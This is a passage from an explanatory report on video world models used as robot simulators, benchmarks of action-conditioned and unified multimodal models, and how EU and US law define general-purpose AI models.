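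Unfamiliar scenes were a harder test for the simulator. An image editor added a coloured cloth as a new background, a soft toy, or a new object to handle to a photograph of the table, and another fine-tuned copy of Veo 2 generated the other three camera views. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real props. The simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce the best policy's performance the least, the cloth more, and the new object the most.

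To measure ranking errors, the team found, for each condition, the largest real difference in success rate that the simulator had put in the wrong order, then averaged these differences. The average was 0.06, so the ranking mistakes involved only small real differences. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with so few conditions it isn't statistically significant.

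The simulator also showed how policies fail. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. When asked to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, it closed the laptop on the scissors. In another scene, it touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. The team reproduced the two unsafe behaviours with real props. Simulation is a good way to find dangers without exposing anyone to them, but the simulator makes errors, so a policy that behaves safely in it may still be unsafe.

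Most of the reported mistakes involve contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The eight-second limit also rules out most household tasks.

These results support the view that video generators are adaptable. Fine-tuning let Veo 2 accept a new kind of input, though it did not give the model goals. Much of what the model had learned about objects and scenes evidently survived, since the simulator could handle toys and tools that were new to the policies.

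### Closed-loop tests and visual quality

A closed-loop test measures whether a model's predictions help an agent that acts on them, which is stricter than comparing a generated clip with a real one. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that small errors can build up when an agent repeatedly acts on predicted futures. How much they build up depends on the set-up. In the Veo simulator, the policy receives only generated images for all eight seconds, while a robot using V-JEPA 2-AC observes the real world again after every action.

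*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) tested a range of models in the second way, but used conventional simulation software in place of the real world. In the main tests, a language model that can see images proposes several plans. A translation program turns each plan into input the world model accepts, such as a written prompt, a camera path or a list of movements. The world model generates the view that each plan would lead to, and the agent chooses a plan, carries out at least the first part and looks again. In the two tasks that involve identifying objects or answering questions, the agent can also use the generated views as extra evidence.

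The table shows success rates, except for question answering, which has its own score out of 100.

| Task | Agent alone | With the best unmodified generator | With the best fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Explore a building and answer questions | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
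| Handle objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

World models helped considerably with finding and recognising things, which mainly requires predicting how a scene looks from another position. They barely helped with handling objects, adding only four successes in 200 robot trials, which could easily be chance. A weaker robot policy benefited much more, with its success rate rising from 24.0% to 44.7%. This suggests that a world model helps less when the agent already proposes good actions.

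Zhang and colleagues conclude that attractive footage doesn't guarantee success and that controllability matters more. Their results support the first claim well. The agent identified 61.0% of objects with help from SVD, a small, older generator fine-tuned on examples of actions and their effects, and 59.5% with an unmodified version of the much larger Wan 2.2.

The claim about controllability is less well supported. The paper measures controllability by how closely the predicted view resembles the true one, so the score reflects general prediction accuracy as well as how well the model follows controls. And the best result at identifying objects came from Runway's Gen-4, which the agent could control only through written prompts.

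Generating more possible futures also helped. When the fine-tuned SVD generated an average of 11 per episode instead of three, success at identifying objects rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. This is another case where the user can get better results by using more computing, but unlike a pass@k score, it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, because the agent picks between the futures itself.

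### Obeying a control and simulating its effects

A model can move a character exactly as instructed and still get the consequences wrong, for instance by walking the character through a chair. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark designed around this difference. It has 1,474 cases and covers 20 models, grouped by whether the user controls them with camera paths, key presses or written prompts.

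The reaction tests use instructions that don't mention the expected reaction. An instruction might tell a character to walk forward when the starting picture shows stairs, a loose box or another person in the way. The video should then show the character climbing, the box moving or the person stepping aside. Software measures movement and climbing in a 3D reconstruction of the clip. For the other reactions, an AI judge checks ten frames against a list of requirements, and its scores correlate at 0.86 with those of human reviewers.

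| Test (score out of 100) | Best model controlled by key presses | Best model controlled by text |
|---|---|---|
| Character moves as instructed | 55.5 | 37.3 |
| Character adapts to stairs and slopes | 27.5 | 64.4 |
| Objects react to being touched | 33.8 | 76.0 |
| People react to the character | 60.4 | 85.1 |
| Physical processes unfold correctly | 33.4 | 63.8 |

The models with more precise controls had less responsive worlds. Models controlled by camera paths were the most extreme case. The best of them, NeoVerse, scored 97 for following the path, but the user can't make anything in the scene move.

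This doesn't prove that adding action controls makes a model worse at simulating reactions. Only two key-press models, LingBot-World and WorldPlay, could control a visible character well enough to take these tests, and the text-controlled models they were compared with were mostly commercial products, including Veo 3.1. The commercial models may have had better training. Some of them also rewrite prompts, so a language model may have written the missing reaction into the prompt, a possibility Yang, Shang and colleagues acknowledge. Genie 3 wasn't among the 20 models tested.

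Visual quality was again a poor predictor of task performance. The text-controlled models all averaged between 79.6 and 81.0 for appearance, but between 39.9 and 65.0 on the tasks.

Another test gave text-controlled models goals, such as arranging three bolts by height, and Veo 3.1 scored 85. This score measures how well the model shows someone achieving a goal in a video. For a real robot to achieve it, another program would have to work out which movements produce the scene in the video, and the video would have to be physically accurate enough for those movements to work.

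### Unfamiliar robot and game tasks

Vision-language-action models take images and an instruction and output actions, as Gato did, usually without predicting what the actions will do. A separate world model might be unnecessary if these models could already achieve many kinds of goal, but the MultiNet benchmarks suggest that they were far from being able to do so in 2025.

*Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models in Procedurally Generated, Open-Ended Action Environments* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.2 of a benchmark in which five models saw recordings of expert software playing simple video games and had to predict the expert's next move. OpenVLA, a robot model, generally did best, but even in its best game it matched the expert only about 27% of the time. GPT-4o matched the expert 1% of the time in one game. Some of its failures were answers in the wrong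 format, and its results improved noticeably when the team ignored those answers.

Version 1.0 covers a wider range of work, including robot control, cooperative cooking in the game Overcooked, questions about 3D scenes, and software tools. Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested GPT-5, the robot model π0, and Magma, which its developers built to work across several domains. None was consistently good:

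- GPT-5 did best on the language and vision tasks but poorly at Overcooked, as did the other two. It also had the smallest errors on robot control, though its prompts included statistics about the correct movements.
- π0 answered questions by repeating the fragment "increa", and in Overcooked it chose the same two actions again and again.
- Magma often gave coordinates when the question called for a word or a label.

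The result for π0 is less damning than it sounds, because its developers had removed the part that generates text. The MultiNet team put π0's weights into a similar model that still had that part, which was unlikely to work smoothly. The result is still a useful warning, because π0 started from a model that could use language, and training it for robots apparently destroyed that ability.

Both tests also compare a model's action with a recorded one at each step, so a different but equally good move counts as an error. They can't measure how often a model would have won the game or finished the job, and the models tested are now old.

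### The five-level roadmap

A team led by Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University has proposed a scale that puts generators, simulators and robot controllers in a single sequence. 机器之心's *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026), an article from September, explains the five levels using a glass that someone has pushed to the edge of a table:

1. *Generating a world.* The model produces a coherent video of the glass falling and breaking.
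2. *Interacting with a world.* The user can change the viewpoint or the direction of the push, and the scene continues accordingly.
3. *Acting in the world.* The model judges whether the glass will fall and outputs movements with which a robot can catch it.
4. *Autonomous agent.* The system notices the danger without an instruction, gathers more information and changes its approach after a failure.
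5. *Organiser.* The system coordinates several agents, deciding which one catches the glass and which one clears obstacles.

Zhu's team thinks existing systems have reached into the first three levels, but the top two remain open problems. Missing abilities include lasting memory, learning during use and a reliable understanding of cause and effect.

The scale is useful because each level suggests a test and because it separates models that respond to a user from models that act. It is less convincing as a sequence, since V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot, a level 3 ability, but can't generate the video required at level 1. In *WorldExam*, text-controlled generators also simulated reactions better than models built for interaction. The levels may be better understood as separate abilities that a general system would combine. Zhu's team also has a commercial interest in the sequence, since Shengshu,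 the company that publishes the roadmap, makes both the Vidu video generators and the Motus robot models.

Motus2, the newest of those robot models, is the most direct attempt to combine the abilities. It uses one set of weights to propose actions, predict their visible results, and estimate which result is closest to the goal. It was trained on about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings of people, plus more than 100 hours of robot movements and matched human and robot data. According to 机器之心, the tests so far mainly cover particular robots and manipulation tasks.

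### Components or early general systems

The systems above support two views of action-conditioned world models. One is that they are components for other agents. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) classes planning and acting as a separate capability from world modelling, so a weather emulator or a video generator can be a world model without containing a planner. World Labs, AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's company, likewise distinguishes between renderers, which output pixels, simulators, which output states of the world, and planners, which output actions.

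The opposing view is that prediction and action should be combined, and that current models are early versions of a general system. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats a world model as an internal simulator that an agent uses to choose actions. *WorldFoundry* (2026) reserves the term "generative world model" for systems that keep a lasting state, predict the effects of interventions and revise that state using new observations. Zhu's team similarly describes understanding, imagination and action as a single loop.

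One way to compare the views is to ask where a system's skill comes from. In *World-in-World*, the world model is clearly a component, because it can't identify anything without the agent, which identifies half the objects even with no world model. V-JEPA 2-AC is harder to classify. Nearly all its skill in choosing movements comes from the world model, because its planner is a generic search method with no built-in information about arms or cups. But people chose the goals and broke the harder tasks into stages.

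A model can be general-purpose even if it is only one component of a larger system. Language models also need other software to book a flight or run a program, and few people would call them specialists for that reason. A world model that could predict the effects of any robot's actions in any building would be general-purpose even if it never chose an action. No current model comes close to this. Genie 3 generates many kinds of environments but supports a narrow range of actions, and V-JEPA 2-AC and the Veo simulator each worked with one type of robot.

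The component view therefore fits most current systems better, with Motus2 the most likely exception. Its design removes the main objection to the early-general view because it uses the same weights to propose actions, predict their outcomes and evaluate them. But a combined design can still be narrow, and π0 shows that a model can lose old abilities while gaining the ability to act. The early-general view would be much stronger if a single model could control different robots in unfamiliar places and pursue goals its developers had not prepared it for, without people supplying the intermediate steps.

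## Multimodal models that both understand and generate

A company can also make a more general system by combining models. A language model that answers questions and a video generator that makes clips can together do everything that either can do alone. Whether the pair counts as one general-purpose model depends on whether the thing being classified is a network (one set of trained weights), a system (a network plus its helper programs) or a product (whatever the customer pays for).

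### Three ways to join understanding and generation

Some models use a single network to both understand and generate. *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, 2025), a talk about measuring such models, gives several examples. Emu3 predicts the next token for text, images and video alike. Show-o uses one transformer but generates text token by token and images by diffusion. Janus has one encoder for images it interprets and another for images it generates, so a single model can contain parts used only for understanding or only for generation.

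A language model can call a video generator as a tool by writing a prompt, and the generator returns a clip. The generator receives only the prompt and any attached files. Suppose a user uploads footage of someone limping and asks for a cartoon character with the same walk. The prompt can mention a limp in the left leg, but it can't convey the exact movement.

Some products combine several networks behind one interface, so a customer who requests a video can't tell how many networks helped make it. Veo's interface is a mild example because it has a hidden prompt rewriter.

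Adding a language model to a video generator makes the whole system more general but doesn't change the generator itself. Helper programs can also make a difference. *General Agent Evaluation* tested five agent designs with each of five language models on six benchmarks, including software engineering and customer service. With the same language model, changing the design shifted results by up to 12 percentage points, but the choice of language model mattered more. None of these were video systems. If the same holds for them, most of the breadth of a system that joins a language model to a video generator probably comes from the language model.

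Whether to evaluate the product or the network therefore depends on the claim. A buyer should judge the product, but a claim that training on video produces general abilities needs evidence about the network.

### The case of Gemini Omni Flash

Google's documents list different inputs and outputs for Gemini Omni Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists audio as an input and video with sound as the only output, while Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* marks audio as unsupported and lists text as a second output. The Google Cloud page for version 1.1 has the same entries, so a change between versions doesn't explain the difference. Google DeepMind's specification for developers, also for version 1.1, lists text, images and video as inputs and only video as output. The differences may be in the services that offer the model rather than in the network.

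The documents also leave open whether Omni is one network or several. The model card describes a transformer with "native multimodal support" for its inputs and says that it combines Gemini's intelligence with Google's generative media models. This could describe either a single jointly trained network or a language model connected to a video generator. *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, Google's guide for developers, says that a full response includes a "thought" step before the video. One network could produce both the thought and the video, or a language model could write the thought and pass it to a separate video generator.

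If Omni outputs only video, its wide range of inputs adds less to its generality than it seems to, because users can specify what they want in more ways but still get only a video. Omni must still interpret those inputs. To edit a video through conversation, for example, it has to find the object the user is talking about. The model card lists planned evaluations of generating video from text, images or references, editing video, and generating images, but none of answering questions. Judged by its uses, this version of Omni is closer to a very flexible video tool than to a general assistant. A version that also answers in text can more reasonably be called general, and the Gemini app, one of the products that include Omni, is clearly general-purpose.

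### What synergy means

Some researchers think breadth is not enough, however a developer achieves it. They look for *synergy*, where learning one kind of task makes a model better at another. For example, a model might become better at solving geometry problems because it has learned to draw geometric diagrams.

General-Level's *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM* (multimodal large language model), a page from a project on measuring multimodal models, defines synergy more exactly. Synergy exists between two tasks, A and B, if a model trained on both outperforms both a model trained only on A and a model trained only on B.

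Checking this directly requires three training runs for every pair of tasks. Outsiders can't do that for a finished commercial model, and it would be extremely expensive for the developer. General-Level instead assumes that a model with more synergy is more likely to beat the best specialists, so it counts each win over a specialist as evidence of synergy.

### How General-Level scores a model

*On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the General-Level scale and its accompanying set of tests, General-Bench. General-Bench has 702 tasks and 325,876 test items covering images, video, audio, 3D data and language. Except for the language tasks, each task tests either comprehension, such as answering a question about a picture, or generation.

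| Level | Intended meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialist | The specialist's own result on its task |
| 2 | Generalist without synergy | Average of the comprehension and generation averages |
| 3 | Synergy between tasks | The same, but any result below the best specialist's counts as zero |
| 4 | Synergy between comprehension and generation | Harmonic mean of the two averages used at Level 3 |
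| 5 | Synergy across all kinds of data, including language | Level 4 score, reduced according to results on language tasks |

Let *c* be a model's average comprehension result and *g* its average generation result, after every result below the specialist's has become zero. Let *n* be the same kind of average for language tasks. All three run from 0 to 100. Then

*S*₃ = (*c* + *g*) / 2,

*S*₄ = 2*cg* / (*c* + *g*),

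*S*₅ = *S*₄ × *n* / 100.

*S*₄ is zero unless a model beats at least one specialist in comprehension and at least one in generation. The scores for Levels 2 to 4 are averages over four kinds of data (images, video, audio and 3D), and a task the model can't attempt counts as zero. A model belongs to the highest level at which it scores above zero.

To see how this works, suppose the benchmark had only four tasks, all involving video.

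| | Best specialist | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension: answer questions | 80 | 79 | 82 |
| Comprehension: track an object | 70 | 69 | 30 |
| Generation: make a clip from text | 75 | 74 | 76 |
| Generation: edit a clip | 60 | 59 | 20 |
| **Level 2 score** | | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| **Level 3 score** | | 0 | 39.5 |
| **Level 4 score** | | 0 | 39.4 |

Model X scores one point below the specialist on every task, so it stays at Level 2. Model Y is bad at two tasks but beats the specialist on the other two. Its comprehension average is (82 + 0)/2 = 41 and its generation average is (76 + 0)/2 = 38, which puts it at Level 4. If Y also beat the specialist on one of two language tasks, with a score of 84, *n* would be 42 and its Level 5 score would be 39.4 × 0.42 = 16.6.

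The real benchmark has hundreds of tasks, so a model can reach Level 3 by beating a single specialist. The score within a level is therefore much more informative than the level itself.

A text-to-video generator with perfect results on every video generation task would score 12.5 at Levels 2 and 3, because it would earn half the marks for video and none for the other three kinds of data. It would score zero at Level 4. A text-only language model would score zero at every level from 2 to 5, however many kinds of work it could do. General-Level therefore measures generality only among multimodal models. Omni's place on the scale would depend partly on whether testers used a service that lets it answer in text, because many comprehension tasks require written answers.

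### How many models reached the higher levels

Fei and colleagues tested more than 100 models. In *GPT-4V Only Reaches Level-2?*, Okonkwo reports that most were at Level 2, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, which could attempt nearly all the tasks it was meant for but rarely beat a specialist. Far fewer reached Level 3. In December 2024, only a handful, including Mini-Gemini, Vitron-V1 and Emu2-37B, were at Level 4, with very low scores. No model reached Level 5.

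Fei reports in his talk that Mini-Gemini had the strongest synergy between comprehension and generation, mainly for images. Synergy between kinds of data was strongest for images and video. Language helped with other kinds of data, but those did not significantly help with language, which explains why no model reached Level 5.

These results are two years old and don't cover Omni or any other current model. They also depend on a comparison that Fei himself calls unfair, though necessary. The specialists had usually trained on data for the specific task, while the generalists had not.

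### Experiments with and without joint training

Synergy is easier to measure in small models, because training several versions takes less compute. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) started from a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and no pretrained vision components. They trained some versions only to understand images, some only to generate them, and some to do both.

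They also compared three designs. The first passed all data through one shared network. The second passed text through the language model and all images through a separate branch. The third used a separate branch only for the images being generated, while the language model processed text and input images. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Design | Training | Documents and charts | Visual and spatial questions | Matching a description | Predicted human preference |
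|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Separate | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| Shared network | Joint | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Branch for all images | Separate | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Branch for all images | Joint | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
| Branch for generated images | Joint | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

In the shared network, joint training slightly improved understanding but made the generated images worse. In the design with a branch for all images, it improved the generated images but made understanding worse. Whether joint training helps therefore depends on the design as well as on the tasks, and it can help one task without helping the other.

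The third design did well at both understanding and generation, but this is weaker evidence of synergy than it looks. Wu and colleagues report no versions of that design trained separately on each task, so the table can't show how much joint training helped. They also trained it to reconstruct partly hidden images, a task that made up 20% of its training mixture.

Their geometry experiment has a better control. They trained three versions of the third design. The first trained on geometry and mathematics problems, the second also learned to generate and edit diagrams, and the last saw the same diagrams but learned to describe them in words.

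| Test | Problems only | Also describing diagrams | Also generating diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| PGPS9K | 72.4 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
| MathVerse | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| MathVista | 71.8 | 73.6 | 74.3 |

Learning to generate diagrams raised the average by 3.0 points, while learning to describe the same diagrams raised it by 1.5. About half of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra data rather than from generation itself. The remaining gain is modest, but it is good evidence that generation can help understanding.

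Training on understanding also improved generation. In an experiment with vector graphics, which store a picture as drawing instructions, one task was to write the instructions for a picture and the other was to draw the picture from its instructions. Joint training raised the writing score from 80.6 to 81.7 and the drawing score from 80.2 to 86.5. With 3D scenes, joint training improved results on eight of nine understanding benchmarks and on every measure of generation. Wu and colleagues conclude that tasks help each other when they require the same knowledge. The models in these experiments generated still images, so the same may not hold for video generators.

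*Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) reports that training on understanding improved generation. *What Generation Knows* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether training on generation improves understanding. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) offers a way to test this without new training runs, by comparing each unified model with the base model it was built from. However, a developer may have changed other things while adding generation.

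### One network against two

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a single network does better than two connected ones at editing a picture from an indirect request, which requires working out what should change. The single network wrote an explicit instruction and then generated the picture. In the two-network version, one trained copy of the model wrote the instruction and another carried it out. All the copies had the same starting point and used the same editing examples.

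The single network solved 68 of the 360 problems on RISEBench (18.9%) and the pair solved 60 (16.7%), a difference that could easily be chance. On KRIS-Bench, the single network led 68.3 to 66.5 overall and scored higher in all three categories. Its advantage is probably real but small.

The test also let the pair pass information along with little loss, because the second copy received the original picture and request as well as the instruction. A system that passed on only a short prompt might do much worse. But a company building a product could pair its generator with a far stronger language model, which might easily outweigh the advantage of a single network.

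### Whether generality requires synergy

Synergy is appealing as a criterion mainly because it rules out a bundle of separate tools sold as one model, in which training one tool never improved another. Other ways of grading multimodal models can fail to rule out such a bundle. *SEED-Bench* (2024), for example, bases its levels on the kinds of data a model can accept and produce, so a bundle could reach the top level by including the right tools.

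But General-Level's shortcut doesn't detect the bundle of specialists either. Its scoring counts a tie with the best specialist as a win, so a program that sent each of the four tasks in the example to its best specialist would tie on all of them and score 71.1 at Level 4, far above Y. Fei's definition of a generalist requires a single model but also allows multimodal agents, which may call other models. Requiring a strict win would help only temporarily, because the bundle could include any specialist released after the benchmark set its reference scores.

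The shortcut is also unreliable for other reasons. A model may beat a specialist because it is larger or newer, with no help from its other tasks. There may also be synergy between a model's tasks even if it doesn't beat a specialist. For example, learning to generate diagrams would still have improved the model's geometry score if a specialist had scored 95 on the same test.

A second objection would hold even if synergy could be measured perfectly. A system could do everything competently without any transfer between tasks, yet fail a test of generality based on synergy. Model X could be such a system, and most people who needed all four jobs done would choose it over Y. Guruprasad and colleagues instead list abilities that any generalist must have, such as spatial reasoning, planning and tool use, without requiring that one improve another.

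Defenders of synergy can reply that the scale still classes X, a Level 2 model, as a generalist. Their more important argument is that possible tasks are unlimited, so no developer can prepare a model for each one separately. A system without transfer would be competent only at the tasks in its training. General-Level presents synergy as the key to progress towards AGI, which is a separate question from which model is most useful today.

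This is a good reason to care about transfer, but results on familiar tasks are a poor measure of it. Gato's broad training, for example, made it worse at Atari but helped smaller versions of it learn two new tasks. Testing a model on unfamiliar tasks is therefore a better way to find out whether it can handle them than counting how many specialist models it beats.

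## How European and American law define a general-purpose model

Regulators can't test every model on hundreds of unfamiliar tasks, so they need a rule that companies can apply to their own models. The European Union's rule is based on how much computing went into training a model and what kind of output it generates. California and New York set a much higher computing threshold because their laws target only the most powerful models.

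### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products. The definition mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data but doesn't require it. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

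The definition therefore covers the range of tasks a model can perform and how well it performs them, but not whether it succeeds at unfamiliar tasks, so a model trained separately for each of 300 jobs could qualify.

Three recitals in the AI Act, explanatory notes that help courts interpret the law, add detail. Recital 97 distinguishes a model from an AI system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. This suggests that lawyers should classify a video generator without crediting it with the abilities of a separate language model in the same product. Recital 98 uses size as a guide, and a model with at least a billion parameters that was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data should count as general. Recital 99 calls large generative models a typical example of general-purpose AI because they can flexibly generate content "such as in the form of text, audio,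 images or video". This passage is the best textual evidence that lawmakers meant to include video generators.

### The Commission's test

None of this tells a company how much generality is "significant". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test that is easier to apply. A model should normally count as a GPAI model if:

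- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

A model that passes the test is still not a GPAI model if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, and one that fails is still a GPAI model if it is general and can do a wide range of tasks competently. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

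The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video generators typically have fewer abilities and uses, but includes them because they can generate many different visual outputs and so, it reasons, can serve many distinct tasks.

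That last step is weak, because one kind of work can produce varied outputs, such as commercials for shoes and for cars. The Commission's argument also doesn't depend on what Wiedemer and colleagues found, so Veo 3 would pass the test even if it had never solved a maze.

### The excluded examples

The guidelines describe eight specialized models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. None is a GPAI model if it can do only the task it was trained for.

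| What the model was trained to do | Does it pass the test, according to the Commission? |
|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Yes, because it generates text |
| Turn text into speech | Yes, because it generates speech |
| Increase the resolution of images | Yes, because it generates images |
| Fill in missing parts of images | Yes, because it generates images |
| Generate music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because the singing counts as speech |
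| Generate sound effects, with poor-quality speech | Yes, because it generates speech |
| Play chess or video games | No |
| Model weather or physical systems | No |

A ninth example is a language model trained with only 10²² FLOP that can't do a wide range of tasks.

The two image examples don't fit the test as written, because it requires a model to generate images *from text*, and a program that sharpens a photograph needs no text. The mistake probably comes from the European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which covered any model that could generate text or images. The result is the same, since a model that only sharpens photographs is too narrow either way.

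The music example is harder to reconcile with the treatment of video. A music model can generate a wide variety of songs, yet the Commission counts generating music as a narrow set of tasks. The Commission could argue that pictures have more uses than songs, from product designs to assembly instructions, but the guidelines don't include that argument.

The draft also excluded a model trained only on computer code, on the grounds that coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final version drops this example and counts code as text, so a pure coding model is now harder to classify.

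### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. In both versions, the Commission tried to turn Recital 98's "billion parameters" and "large amount of data" into one number. For many language models, training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

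The draft relied on four models of roughly the right size, which had used between 3 × 10²¹ and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission later decided that some of these examples were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The final list has eight models, ranging from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The law firm Freshfields points out that fewer models will be presumed to qualify under the higher threshold.

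Seven of those eight models generate language and one generates images. None generates video, so the Commission had no direct evidence that 10²³ FLOP is a sensible threshold for a video model.

The threshold also conflicts with the recital it is based on. One language model on the list has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the minimum in Recital 98, but with 3.3 trillion training tokens it falls just short of 10²³ FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but passes the threshold because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

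### Four cases

The table applies the guidelines to four imaginary models.

| Model | Passes the test? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video model, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | GPAI model, but open to challenge |
| Image upscaler, 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, according to the Commission | Not a GPAI model |
| Versatile language model, 7.5 × 10²² FLOP | No | Uncertain, probably a GPAI model |
| Driving world model controlled only by actions, 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Not a GPAI model |

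Most large commercial text-to-video models probably pass the compute threshold, although developers rarely publish the figure. By the formula above, a model with 14 billion parameters, like the larger GenCeption, would reach the threshold after training on about 1.2 trillion tokens. A real video model would probably need fewer tokens, because the formula leaves out computation that grows with the length of the input, and videos are long.

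The developer could still argue that the model is too narrow. That argument would be strong for a model that only animates talking faces but weak for one like Veo 3, because the Commission has already accepted that generating varied footage can serve a wide range of tasks. But a court would start from the act itself and would have to decide whether different kinds of footage are "distinct tasks". If it decided they weren't, the developer's opponents would need evidence such as the 62-task survey, and would have to show that succeeding once in 12 attempts is "competent". That would be difficult for Veo 3's weaker tasks but much easier for the perception tasks.

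The upscaler is the easiest case to classify because it is one of the Commission's own examples. Its classification could change if a company made it by retraining an image generator and the retrained model still followed other instructions.

Recital 98 supports classifying a small, versatile model as GPAI, and so does the exception for models below the threshold. But the guidelines give no example of a model that qualifies under this exception, so a developer can't tell how much evidence it would take. The draft guidelines included one, a model trained only on speech that fell outside the draft's test but qualified because benchmarks showed that it could do about as much as a text model. Small models with wide abilities may become more common through *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards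 the small one's total.

The driving world model neither generates language nor takes text, so it fails the test however much compute was used to train it. It is also narrow, because it can simulate only roads and traffic. The answer is less certain if the user can also type a description of the weather or the traffic. The model would then arguably generate video from text, and only its narrowness would keep it out of the GPAI category.

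A world model could be much more general than this one and still fail the test. A model that predicted the effects of any robot's movements in any building would fail if it took only movements as input, while a text-to-video model that only made attractive footage would pass. Someone would have to argue that the world model qualified under the exception.

### Retrained and combined models

Legal classification also depends on what counts as one model. The Commission treats anything a developer does to a model after the main training run as further development of the same model. If Google sold Vision Banana, a retrained version of its image generator Nano Banana Pro, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as the same model, even though only Vision Banana can measure distances well.

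According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, an outside company that retrains a model normally becomes the provider of a new GPAI model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This rule would exempt most of the work that turns generators into vision models. Jadon and colleagues' larger Open Vision Banana took 79 hours on 32 processors, or about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP if those were Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed. Even if the original generator had only just reached 10²³ FLOP, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about seven times as much. A modest amount of retraining can therefore greatly widen what a model does without creating new duties for the company that did it.

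### What follows from GPAI status

Providers of general-purpose AI models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

A stricter category covers GPAI models with "systemic risk", meaning those as capable as the most advanced models. The act presumes that a GPAI model belongs in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the presumption but must supply evidence that its model isn't among the most capable. A video generator's developer might well succeed if the model couldn't match leading models at reasoning or software. The developer can't avoid the category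 by citing safety measures such as content filters, since the Commission would treat those as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

Some European rules apply to video generators whether or not they are GPAI models. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already generating synthetic images or video before August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the act's transparency rules. A ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect the same day.

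### Changes and enforcement since the summer of 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. None of the eight main changes that Orrick lists concerns the definition of a GPAI model, and the law firm Steptoe states in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment does not delay the duties of GPAI providers.

The classification now matters more because the Commission's AI Office has gained sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company or group builds on its own GPAI model. If a company's video generator is a GPAI model, the AI Office therefore also supervises the video apps the company builds on it.

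The Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules, and asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and outside testing. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies, so the requests don't show whether the AI Office regards any particular video generator as a GPAI model. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents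 GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have checked the criteria themselves. In practice, the developer's own lawyers are usually the first to decide whether a model counts as GPAI.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other major modifications. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

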